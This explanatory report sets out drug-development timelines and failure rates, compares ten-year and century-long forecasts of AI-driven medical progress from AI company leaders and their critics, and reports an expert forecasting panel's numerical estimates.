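# How soon AI could speed up biology and medicine: forecasts of a decade and forecasts of a century

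## From laboratory finding to treated disease: the steps, their length and their failure rates

Drug development, which turns a finding about the body into a treatment that doctors can prescribe, usually takes more than a decade, and most drugs that reach human trials fail there. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work, mainly in the laboratory, and people disagree widely about how much time it will save. The heads of some AI companies expect most diseases to become curable within about ten years. Research funders once set a similar goal for the end of the century, and many drug developers call the ten-year forecast impossible. Which forecast is closer to the truth depends heavily on how long each step from laboratory to patient takes and how often drugs fail along the way.

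### One drug, step by step

Suppose a company wants to treat a chronic inflammation of the gut. It begins by choosing a target, the molecule or process in the body that the drug should change. Most projects look for a protein, as Szalay explains in *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The company's biologists notice that one protein is overactive in patients' gut tissue, and they need to know whether it drives the inflammation or is a by-product of it. Experiments on cells and genetic data from patients can strengthen the case that the protein drives the inflammation, but the decisive test, blocking it in people who have the disease, is still years away.

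Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the protein and preferably little else. Laboratory equipment can test hundreds of thousands to millions of small molecules in a few days, but there may be around 10<sup>60</sup> possible drug-like molecules, so these searches cover almost none of them. The chemists rework a molecule that binds to the protein, called a "hit", over many rounds until it binds more selectively and the body absorbs and distributes it well. Researchers then test the compound in animals, where it must be non-toxic and improve the disease, or at least the version of it that they can produce in a mouse. The Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives 2 to 6.5 years for the laboratory and animal work.

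A compound that the company picks for testing in people is a candidate. In the United States the company must first send its animal and toxicity data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. Human trials then run in three phases:

- In Phase I, 20 to 80 healthy volunteers take the drug. The company learns which doses are safe and how much of the drug reaches the blood. This takes about a year and a half.
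- Phase II involves up to 100 or so people who have the disease and takes about two years. It gives the first signs of whether the drug works and at what dose. For the gut drug, this is also the first real test of the idea that the protein drives the inflammation.
- Phase III must confirm the benefit in a large group, anywhere from 300 to 30,000 patients, usually by comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. It also supplies most of the safety data, because, as the FDA notes, larger and longer studies are more likely to reveal rare or long-term side effects.

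The company then submits the results to the FDA, whose staff decide whether the benefits justify the risks. Their review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 months since 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Approval makes the drug available, but patients benefit only if doctors prescribe it, someone pays for it and people keep taking it. Safety studies, sometimes called Phase IV, continue after approval.

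### How long it takes

Published durations differ partly because researchers measure from different starting points. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to marketing authorisation, for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. That figure includes the regulator's review, so adding review time would count it twice. Several years of earlier laboratory and animal work bring the total to roughly the 12 to 15 years that OpenAI gives for the path from research to approval. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 14 years from first idea to launch. The time a treatment takes from idea to patients is its latency.

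Regulatory review takes up a small part of a drug's development time. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* covers FDA approvals from 2015 to 2022. For drugs that used none of the agency's faster routes, the median clinical development time was 7.2 years up to the company's application for approval and 8.3 years with the review included.

Development times vary widely around these medians. Brown and colleagues found that some drugs took under 5 years and others over 20. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, a white paper from the health-data company IQVIA, Smith, Hart and colleagues again found a median of about 8 years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. Infectious-disease drugs were quicker, at 7.6 years, and drugs for immune disorders were slower, at 9.2, so the imagined gut drug would probably be relatively slow. The fastest drug they describe,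 the lung-cancer treatment sotorasib, took about 2.8 years. Its developer tested it only in patients whose tumours carried a particular mutation, and the FDA accepted tumour shrinkage as provisional evidence of benefit. In *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, a study of European approvals, two COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest, at eight months, and one antibiotic took 223 months, or more than 18 years.

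The industry as a whole has not been getting faster. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for end-to-end clinical development at 10 years in 2025. This measure is probably broader than the one behind the 8-year figures, since counts of whole programmes can include the planning between trials, so the difference does not show a two-year increase. But development did lengthen in 2025, matching its longest duration of the past decade (Roland, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, 2026), partly because the gaps between trials grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026).

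### How often drugs fail

The likelihood of approval is the share of candidates entering Phase I that win approval. The most widely used estimate comes from an analysis of 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies between 2011 and 2020, which Schuhmacher and colleagues summarise. The analysis gives a success rate for each step, and the last column of the table below applies those rates to 1,000 candidates.

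| Step | Share that pass | Remaining from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase II to Phase III | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase III to application for approval | 57.8% | 87 |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 79 |

The overall likelihood is the product of the four rates:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

Of 1,000 candidates that enter Phase I, about 79 are approved, which is 7.9%, or about one in 13. Phase I and Phase II together eliminate 850. Phase II has the lowest pass rate because most drugs first have to work in patients at that stage, and a wrong choice of target, made years earlier, usually shows up then. Only about eight of the 1,000 fail at the regulator's review. Some of the other losses have little to do with the drug itself, since companies also drop candidates for business reasons.

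Other estimates run from under 7% to over 25%. The US Congressional Budget Office, in *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, uses about 12%. Schuhmacher and colleagues' own figure, for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, is 14.3%, which means about six candidates in seven failed. AbbVie had the lowest rate, at 8.1%, and Amgen the highest, at 22.8%. (The 14.3% is the average of the companies' rates. Pooling all 274 approvals and 2,092 drugs gives 13.1%.) Much of the gap between 8% and 14% probably comes from how success is counted. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each drug once and looked only for its first approval. If a company tries a drug in three diseases and it works in only one, they would count one success, whereas counting each programme separately would give one success and two failures.

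The failures also explain much of the cost, because the price of one approved drug includes the money that went into the others.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues coined the term "Eroom's law" for a long decline in the productivity of drug research. From 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady, rapid improvement of computer chips. The decline is usually given as 80-fold. Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts it at roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, which is consistent with a halving every nine years. The number of approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug climbed.

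The decline is puzzling because the tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. OpenAI cites an 800-fold gain in combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many compounds at once, and a billion-fold gain in DNA sequencing. Scannell offers two linked explanations. The first is that old drugs stay just as effective and become cheap once their patents expire, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a good, inexpensive rival. This pushes companies towards diseases where research has always gone badly, such as advanced Alzheimer's. The second is that laboratory models of these diseases have low predictive validity, meaning that results in cells, animals or a computer match results in patients poorly. On his account, a better model generally helps more than the ability to test a hundred times as many compounds.

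If Scannell is right, the effect of AI will depend a good deal on where it helps. Designing more good molecules would resemble the earlier improvements that failed to stop the decline. Choosing better targets, or better predicting what will happen in patients, would address the cause he identifies.

The trend broke around 2010. The FDA approved an average of 38 new drugs a year from 2010 to 2019, 60% more than in the previous decade, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, which expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years. The industry's throughput, the number of new drugs each year, can rise even if latency, the time from laboratory finding to treatment, stays the same.

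Scannell describes the improvement as modest next to the earlier fall, and links it to genetic methods that work best for rare diseases with a simple inherited cause. Each new drug therefore has fewer eligible patients than before. Costs have also kept rising. In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, large companies' average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rises from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of data from the 200 largest firms, gives a higher figure, above $3.5 billion, and concludes that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive".

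### Discovery, treatment and health

Forecasts about AI and medicine often fail to distinguish between a scientific discovery, an approved treatment and a fall in the number of people who are ill or dying. For the gut drug, the discovery is that a certain protein drives the inflammation. The treatment exists once a regulator approves a drug that blocks the protein. The number of people suffering from the disease may not fall until much later, and may hardly fall at all if the drug is only slightly better than what patients already take.

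The delay between discovery and treatment is much longer than the 12 to 15 years of a single drug project. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014, and traced when research on their targets began. The median starting year was 1974. First human trials came a median of 28 years after the start of research, and approval after 36. Most of that time went into learning enough about the target. When companies began trials before research on the target had matured, development took longer, at 11.5 years against 8.5 for the rest. These findings suggest that a burst of AI-made discoveries might not become medicines for a long time, but the decades of basic research are also the part that an AI able to do a biologist's work would speed up most directly.

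The link between treatment and health is even weaker. The Congressional Budget Office cautions that the number of approvals does not reflect how effective the new drugs are or how many people might benefit. Scannell writes that most new drugs bring only marginal gains, while a few, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, matter enormously. Doctors can also take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug. A forecast that approvals will double therefore does not imply that health gains will double.

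The word "cure" causes similar trouble. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan announced a science programme to "cure, prevent or manage" all diseases within their children's lifetime, as Zuckerberg put it in *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*. A cure removes a disease, as antibiotics do with many infections; prevention stops people from getting it, as vaccines do; and management limits the harm while the disease remains, as insulin does for diabetes. Managing every disease is a far weaker goal than curing every disease. It is also vaguer, because doctors already manage most common diseases to some degree, and it is unclear how well they would have to do so to meet the goal.

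### The fast path and the slow path

On the fast path, several decades' worth of expected medical progress arrives within about ten years of AI becoming able to do most of a biologist's work, whenever that happens. If drug development takes as long as it does now, a drug first thought of at the start of those ten years would reach patients only after they ended. The fast path therefore needs either faster development or a large contribution from drugs already in development when the period begins.

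On the slow path, AI helps, but the large gains in health arrive over many decades, up to 2100. Zuckerberg's original goal fits this path. He noted that life expectancy had been rising by about a quarter of a year per year, and that if it kept rising at that rate, the average would reach 100 around the end of the century.

The same progress might also take somewhere between a decade and a century, such as 25 or 30 years. Diseases with a well-understood genetic cause could become treatable quickly while Alzheimer's did not, or researchers could make many discoveries within a few years but need much longer to complete the trials that would turn them into treatments.

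## What AI company leaders, research funders and drug makers have predicted

In 2016 Zuckerberg and Chan set a goal of helping researchers cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. In November 2025 they wrote in *An update from our founders* that, with advances in AI, this "may be possible much sooner", but they gave no date. They also restated the original aim as helping scientists to "cure or prevent all diseases this century". Leaving out "manage" makes the goal harder, because treatments such as insulin, which controls diabetes without curing it, would no longer count.

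Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg will give the vast majority of their philanthropic resources to Biohub, their group of research institutes. Its scientists plan to generate new data and use them to train AI models of cells and the immune system.

### The ten-year forecasts

The best-known ten-year forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period begins once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for long periods and runs in millions of copies.

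The compression factor is the number of years that progress would take without AI, divided by the number it takes with AI. It is 10 if Amodei's forecast means 50 years of progress in 5, or 100 in 10, but pairing the ends of his ranges the other way gives 5 or 20. He argued that a few major discoveries drive most progress in biology and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. He was open to an even higher factor, up to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. But he strongly doubted that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat some of them. He described the essay as guesswork and wrote that everything in it "could very easily be wrong".

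The essay also lists outcomes, including an end to most cancers and ways to prevent or treat almost every infectious or inherited disease, according to a reply to it, Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. Amodei repeated the forecast in an interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*. According to Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Amodei predicts that cancer, heart disease and other major diseases may be history within 10 years* (2026), he spoke there of AI working with the best scientists, of treatments for most cancers, of preventing Alzheimer's and even of doubling the human lifespan.

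"Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025, in a post quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI. He did not say when this might happen. Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. AI data centres worldwide already have an estimated 30 gigawatts, but companies spread that over every use of AI, so nobody has yet tested Altman's guess.

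By August 2026 Amodei seemed wary of this kind of talk. He wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their promises. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and pledged to avoid empty promises until there were real achievements.

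Amodei still gave dates, however. The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reports that he wrote in a post the same month that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. He repeated the figure on 23 September, when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had just found a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. This time he added a condition, writing that curing most diseases in five to ten years sounded hard but might still happen if researchers could apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development (Sina, *Anthropic CEO: AI could "cure most diseases" within the next 10 years*, 2026).

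The boldest version followed on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic began marketing its shares before its initial public offering (IPO). In a video for investors, Amodei predicted that cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?*. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, were more careful in their letter to the same investors. They wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's, rare genetic diseases and major infectious diseases. That sentence gives no date and doesn't mention mental illness.

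Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division, has spoken of a possible "end of disease", with cures for all illnesses within the next decade. Amodei usually says most illnesses. Hassabis has also argued that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks, but that covers only the laboratory part of the work. Human trials and review take a median of 8.3 years, so even with instant discovery, nearly all the cures would have to enter trials within about two years to meet his ten-year forecast.

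Some technology executives expect a longer wait. Phoenix reports that Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, thinks AI may help conquer cancer within the lifetime of the present generation. That could mean several decades, which would fit the slow path.

### Counting from powerful AI and counting from today

In 2024, Amodei forecast what would follow once powerful AI existed, but left open when, or whether, that would happen. His forecast in the investor video instead counts from the day he made it. A reader who sees "5 to 10 years after powerful AI" followed two years later by "less than a decade" could easily conclude that the expected date has moved closer.

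Amodei's predicted date has hardly moved. In the 2024 essay, he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and he noted that on such an aggressive timeline the results would come 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036. "Five to ten years", said in September 2026, gives the same range, and "less than a decade", said that November, ends in late 2036. He is now firmer about the date. In 2024, the year 2036 was the far end of his optimistic case, and he added that powerful AI might take much longer, whereas in the video it is simply his forecast.

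Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, falls somewhere between the two. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Adding 5 to 10 years to the short estimate gives 2032 to 2038. The video's deadline is therefore a little tighter than his own figures from ten months earlier, unless powerful AI arrives early or the medical work takes less than the full ten years. People who repeat a forecast also tend to drop such conditions. Fortune (2026) described the essay as predicting that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, which is a firmer claim than Amodei made in the sentence quoted above.

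Dropping the condition matters because it changes how likely the forecast is to come true. Take someone who sees a 50% chance that powerful AI exists by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance that most diseases become curable within ten years of its arrival. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) The conditional forecast has a probability of 50%. For the calendar forecast, "most diseases curable by the end of 2036", both things have to happen:

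0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The true figure is somewhat above 25%, since powerful AI might arrive in 2028 and still leave enough time. But it can be far below 50%, and the gap widens as the arrival date of powerful AI becomes less certain. If Amodei now thinks powerful AI is months away, counting from its arrival gives nearly the same date as counting from today, so leaving out the condition makes little difference to his forecast. Anyone less sure would need to add the expected wait.

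The forecast in the video has the advantage of being easier to test, because it sets a date. If most of these diseases are still common in 2037, it will be wrong, while the 2024 forecast might still be defended on the ground that powerful AI came late or never came.

The promised outcome has also shifted, from decades of progress to cures for most diseases and then to diseases that are relics. A century of medical progress need not end any particular disease, and the last hundred years of it ended very few. A disease becomes a relic only when almost nobody has it, which can happen long after a remedy exists. Smallpox disappeared in the late 1970s, almost two centuries after Edward Jenner's vaccine. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay had a different goal for each of the four diseases in the video, whereas "relics of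 the past" sets the same goal for all of them.

Amodei had already expressed this ambition in 2024, when he hoped that today's children, once grown up, would hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or bubonic plague. He wrote that if everything on his list came about in 7 to 12 years, it would eliminate most of humanity's ancient scourges at once. In the video, this outcome is presented as expected, without the earlier condition.

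### Why critics reject the ten-year date

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, responded to the video by saying that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Constantin reports that doctors and a biotechnology executive also objected. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug maker Vertex, dismissed such projections as "complete BS", citing his company's disappointing trials of about 50 AI firms. According to Shrivastav, drug developers usually explain their doubts by saying that finding a promising molecule is an early step, and that the tests after it take up most of a development cycle of 10 to 12 years.

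A longer case against the ten-year date appeared in Transformer in August 2026, in reply to Amodei's post. Its author, who trained as a neuroscientist, begins with AI's greatest success in biology. In 2021 the Google company DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for the three-dimensional shape of every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half as many by hand. But AlphaFold had unusual advantages:

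- A large and clean collection of measured protein structures, the Protein Data Bank, already existed.
- The desired answer was always of the same kind, a shape.
- Scientists already had ways to check whether a predicted shape was right.

Cancer research has none of these. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, there is no equivalent data bank, and the answer might be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Many of the necessary measurements do not exist yet and are hard to make. For instance, researchers have to kill a tumour cell to see what is inside it, so they cannot watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Older records are of limited help. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in the article, says the industry has piles of data that it does not know how to clean and sort, and that doing so may not be possible.

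Amodei had anticipated part of this objection. In his 2024 essay, he describes AI as a virtual biologist that could collect missing data by designing experiments and having robots or human staff carry them out, rather than as a tool for analysing existing data. The reply in Transformer is that collecting the data would still be slow. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says that industrial robots still struggle with biological research, which requires many small decisions and human dexterity. Human staff could do the work instead, as Amodei suggests, but millions of AI scientists would soon have more experiments than the available staff could run. Some measurements would be slow regardless of staffing, because testing whether a treatment lengthens a monkey's life, for example, requires waiting for the monkey to die.

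Forecasters disagree most sharply about human trials. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. An average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a huge study can detect such a small gain. He argues that very effective treatments are approved faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were, in nine months. He expects many such treatments, and in a later essay on policy he asks regulators not to treat them with "excessive skepticism". Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, responds that a better drug does not always take less time to prove, because a trial that measures whether patients are still free of cancer after five years has to follow them for five years.

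Amodei and Teslo each seem right about a different kind of disease. When patients soon die without treatment, a small, short trial should be enough to show that a very good drug works. Alzheimer's and heart disease usually develop over decades, so the benefit of a preventive treatment is hard to see at first unless doctors can rely on an early sign, such as a blood marker. Amodei and Teslo both want better early signs, but researchers have to check any new marker against what later happens to patients, and for now that evidence comes from trials that run at today's pace.

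When Transformer published its article, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, although investors had put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. This is a common argument against the forecasts, but drugs usually take 12 to 15 years to develop, so few begun in 2020 would be on sale by 2026 even if AI had helped a great deal. The absence of such drugs is evidence against claims that AI has already transformed medicine, but only weak evidence about what powerful AI would do.

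Several critics expect a good deal from AI all the same. Asked whether AI will cure cancer, Eric Kelsic, chief executive of Dyno Therapeutics, answers no. Asked whether it will be a critical part of how people cure all disease, he answers "absolutely yes". Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says AI is already in use "for everything", and *MIT Technology Review*, which interviewed him, called Amodei's claims doubtful on their face. (Both remarks come by way of Barlark's *Relics of the Past, Less Than a Decade, Terms and Conditions Apply* (2026), a satirical column written by an AI model.)

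The two sides therefore contradict each other less often than the headlines suggest. Lauterbach denies that anyone will cure three groups of diseases by 2036. He could be right even if 50 years of ordinary progress arrived by then, because that much progress might not include a cure for Alzheimer's. His view contradicts what Amodei said in the investor video, but possibly not what Amodei said in 2024.

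### The forecasts side by side

| Speaker | Starting condition | Outcome | Horizon | Stated confidence | Speaker's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg and Chan, 2016 | None | All diseases cured, prevented or managed | Their children's lifetime | A goal | Fund the research |
| Zuckerberg and Chan, 2025 | Advances in AI | All diseases cured or prevented | "Much sooner" than 2100 | "May be possible" | Fund the research; Zuckerberg also runs Meta, which builds AI |
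| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI exists | 50 to 100 years of progress | 5 to 10 years after that | "Could very easily be wrong" | Runs Anthropic |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI keeps improving as expected; 10 gigawatts of computing | A way to cure cancer | None given | "Maybe" | Runs OpenAI |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI used at every stage of research and development | Most diseases cured | 5 to 10 years from now | Possible, though it sounds hard | Runs Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares |
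| Amodei, November 2026 | None in the forecast itself | Four groups of diseases become relics | Less than 10 years from now | "I think" | Selling shares to the public |
| Hassabis, as reported in November 2026 | None reported | All illnesses curable | Within 10 years | A possibility | Heads Google's AI division; founded the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs |
| Haas, as reported in November 2026 | None reported | Cancer conquered | The present generation's lifetime | "May" | Runs a company whose chip designs AI firms use |
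| Lauterbach, November 2026 | None | No cure for cancer, Alzheimer's or mental illness | Within 10 years | Certain: calls a cure impossible | No obvious commercial stake |
| Leiden, as reported in November 2026 | None | Rejects the ten-year forecasts | Within 10 years | "Complete BS" | Chairs a drug maker |

Nobody in the table gives a probability. "I think, less than a decade" could mean 55% confidence or 95%, a difference that would matter to an investor or a health ministry. Lauterbach comes closest, since "impossible" means a probability near zero, but that much certainty is rarely justified in forecasts about a fast-moving technology.

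### What the speakers stand to gain

Amodei made his boldest forecast in a video meant to sell shares, which is a good reason to discount its wording. Anthropic also has a growing business in medicine. It sells AI to drug companies for work from discovery to clinical trials, and its founders tell investors that the AI can cut the time needed to write trial reports "from months to minutes". It has bought several biotechnology start-ups, begun its own search for drugs and opened a laboratory in San Francisco, as Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO: "Cancer and Alzheimer's will be relics of the past within 10 years"*. OpenAI was also heading for an IPO in August 2026, according to Ma. Altman's remark about 10 gigawatts is an argument for building the data centres his company needs.

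The share sale cannot explain the whole forecast, though, because Amodei published the claim of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years two years before the sale, in an essay full of qualifications. Anthropic needed investors then too, so he was not disinterested. His estimate of the speed has stayed the same since, but he has not always included the qualifications. The qualified version probably better reflects what he believes.

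Drug makers, by contrast, have a reason to play down the threat from AI. A company such as Vertex is valuable partly because inventing medicines is slow and difficult and few organisations do it well. If AI made it easy, newcomers could compete, and Anthropic has already become one. Yet drug makers would also gain a great deal from cheaper and faster development, and they can buy the same AI tools as anyone else, so their interests may not favour pessimism overall. They know better than AI company leaders how often promising molecules fail in patients, because they have seen it happen, while AI company leaders know more about unreleased models, which they see before outsiders do.

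Many commentators from outside both industries also have stakes or ties. Jory Bell, an investor quoted in Transformer, prefers companies that produce new biological data, which he believes AI most lacks. He worries that broken promises to cure all disease could turn investors and the public against the whole field, which gives him a reason to want modest forecasts. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis, who endorsed Topol's book.

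Funders also have an incentive to make bold predictions, though a weaker one. Zuckerberg and Chan don't sell drugs, but a bold goal helps Biohub attract scientists, and Zuckerberg's company competes in AI. In August 2026 he called on the US government to streamline the testing and approval of new treatments. Amodei has also asked for regulatory reform. Their critics regard this step as the main obstacle, so the forecasts would become somewhat more likely to come true if governments agreed to change it.

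## What forecasting panels expect, in numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, collects more exact forecasts than those of the company leaders and their critics. Since June 2025 it has asked a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), five or six questions about AI roughly once a month. The Institute plans to run the panel for at least three years.

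### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in at least one of the panel's first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

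The panel has no category for biologists, doctors or drug developers. The Institute chose its experts for their knowledge of AI, its economics or its regulation, though a few may also know drug development well. On medical questions, most of them are well-informed outsiders, better placed to judge how quickly AI will improve than how often promising drugs will fail in Phase II trials.

When a question asks for an amount, each member usually gives the three values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The middle value is the member's median, and the Institute reports the median of all the members' medians. "Experts predict 25%" therefore means that half of the experts gave a median of 25% or less and half gave 25% or more.

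The Institute supplies background data and, for most questions, the rules for settling the answer. It pays experts about $167 a survey, with extra prizes for accuracy, and its scoring rewards them for stating what they really believe. This works well for a question about next year, but nobody will collect an accuracy prize for a forecast about 2100 while the panel is running. The median expert also spends only 44 minutes on a whole survey, so the long-range medical forecasts are closer to considered guesses than to research.

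### How many new drugs AI will have discovered

In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered the second survey, which covered AI in science. One question was what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. Recently approved drugs are those that the FDA approved in the year in question or the year before. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its developer reports at least one significant use of AI in finding it, with methods available after 2022.

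The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The three groups largely agreed about 2027 and 2030 but diverged over 2040:

| Group | Median forecast for 2040 | Middle half of the group's forecasts | Typical member's own 25%-to-75% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 43% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 15% to 70% | 21% to 80% |
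| Public | 15% | 7% to 30% | 10% to 23% |

A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in half or more of these sales, and another quarter expected a tenth or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, drug discovery was the only subject in the first three surveys on which superforecasters were more optimistic about AI than the experts.

Panellists with high forecasts mostly argued that AI would be a standard tool of drug research by 2040, so it would help develop nearly every new drug. Several pointed to AI-discovered drugs' good results in Phase I trials. Some thought that one or two very successful drugs could dominate the total. The data the Institute supplied support this view. A new drug earns an average of $600 million in its third year on the market but a median of only $260 million, because a few big sellers pull the average up.

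Forecasters with low estimates stressed that trials and approval take about ten years and that, as far as they knew, no AI-discovered drug had started Phase III. They noted that AI-discovered drugs' advantage in Phase I seemed to disappear in Phase II, and that much of the industry is slow to adopt new methods. AI might also mainly find treatments for rare diseases, which would add little to sales.

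Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "AI-discovered". Panellists with high forecasts tended to read the term broadly, while those with low forecasts asked whether older statistical methods would count. Two people could therefore expect the same drugs to reach the market in 2040 and still give answers of 15% and 60%.

The forecast also measures AI's share of new drugs, not the amount of medical progress. If AI helped to find every new drug in 2040 but companies launched no more drugs than today, and the drugs were no better, the share would be 100% and patients would have gained nothing. A figure of 25% is compatible with the slow path, and also with the fast one if powerful AI arrives late. At today's pace, a typical drug approved in 2039 or 2040 would enter trials around 2031. Unless trials become much shorter, powerful AI that arrives after that will hardly affect the 2040 share.

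### Deaths and life expectancy if AI progress is slow or rapid

The tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about health directly. Panellists gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. These are the median experts' answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

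| Measure | In 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the slow scenario as one where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the rapid scenario as one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues give the longer descriptions that panellists saw in the first survey. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way, and breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories that people run. In the rapid one, AI systems working on their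 own finish years of research in days, weeks or months and can produce "bespoke cancer cures". In a moderate scenario, automated laboratories make quick improvements but no revolutions. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

The rapid scenario is close to what Amodei calls powerful AI, so the experts' answers are a useful check on his forecast. In that scenario, they expect deaths from the three infections to fall by 80% between 2023 and 2050, compared with 34% if AI progress is slow. Even after an 80% fall, half a million people would still die each year, two decades after AI overtook the best human scientists. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because they blamed most of the deaths on weak health systems and poverty. Several expected AI to help by making poor countries richer.

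The figures for life expectancy are further still from the fast path. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, a span of 77 years. From 2023 to 2100 is another 77 years, and the median expert expects a gain of 16 years in that time if AI progress is rapid. At the post-war pace, 16 years of gain would take about 95 years, so the compression factor is modest:

95 ÷ 77 ≈ 1.2

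The estimated speedup from AI is larger when measured against the slow scenario. At that scenario's pace of 6 years gained in 77 years, a 16-year gain would take about 205 years, which makes the speedup a factor of 2.7. Amodei's forecast implies a factor of about 10.

Life expectancy is an imperfect measure of medical progress. Each further year may be harder to gain than the last, and a cure for a painful disease that rarely kills would not raise it. Most of the 16 years could also come in a single decade, and the average would be the same. Still, a panel that expected cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's to disappear by the late 2030s would probably have given a figure well above 95. Zuckerberg reached about 100 just by extending the past trend.

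### Why the gap between the scenarios is not a prediction

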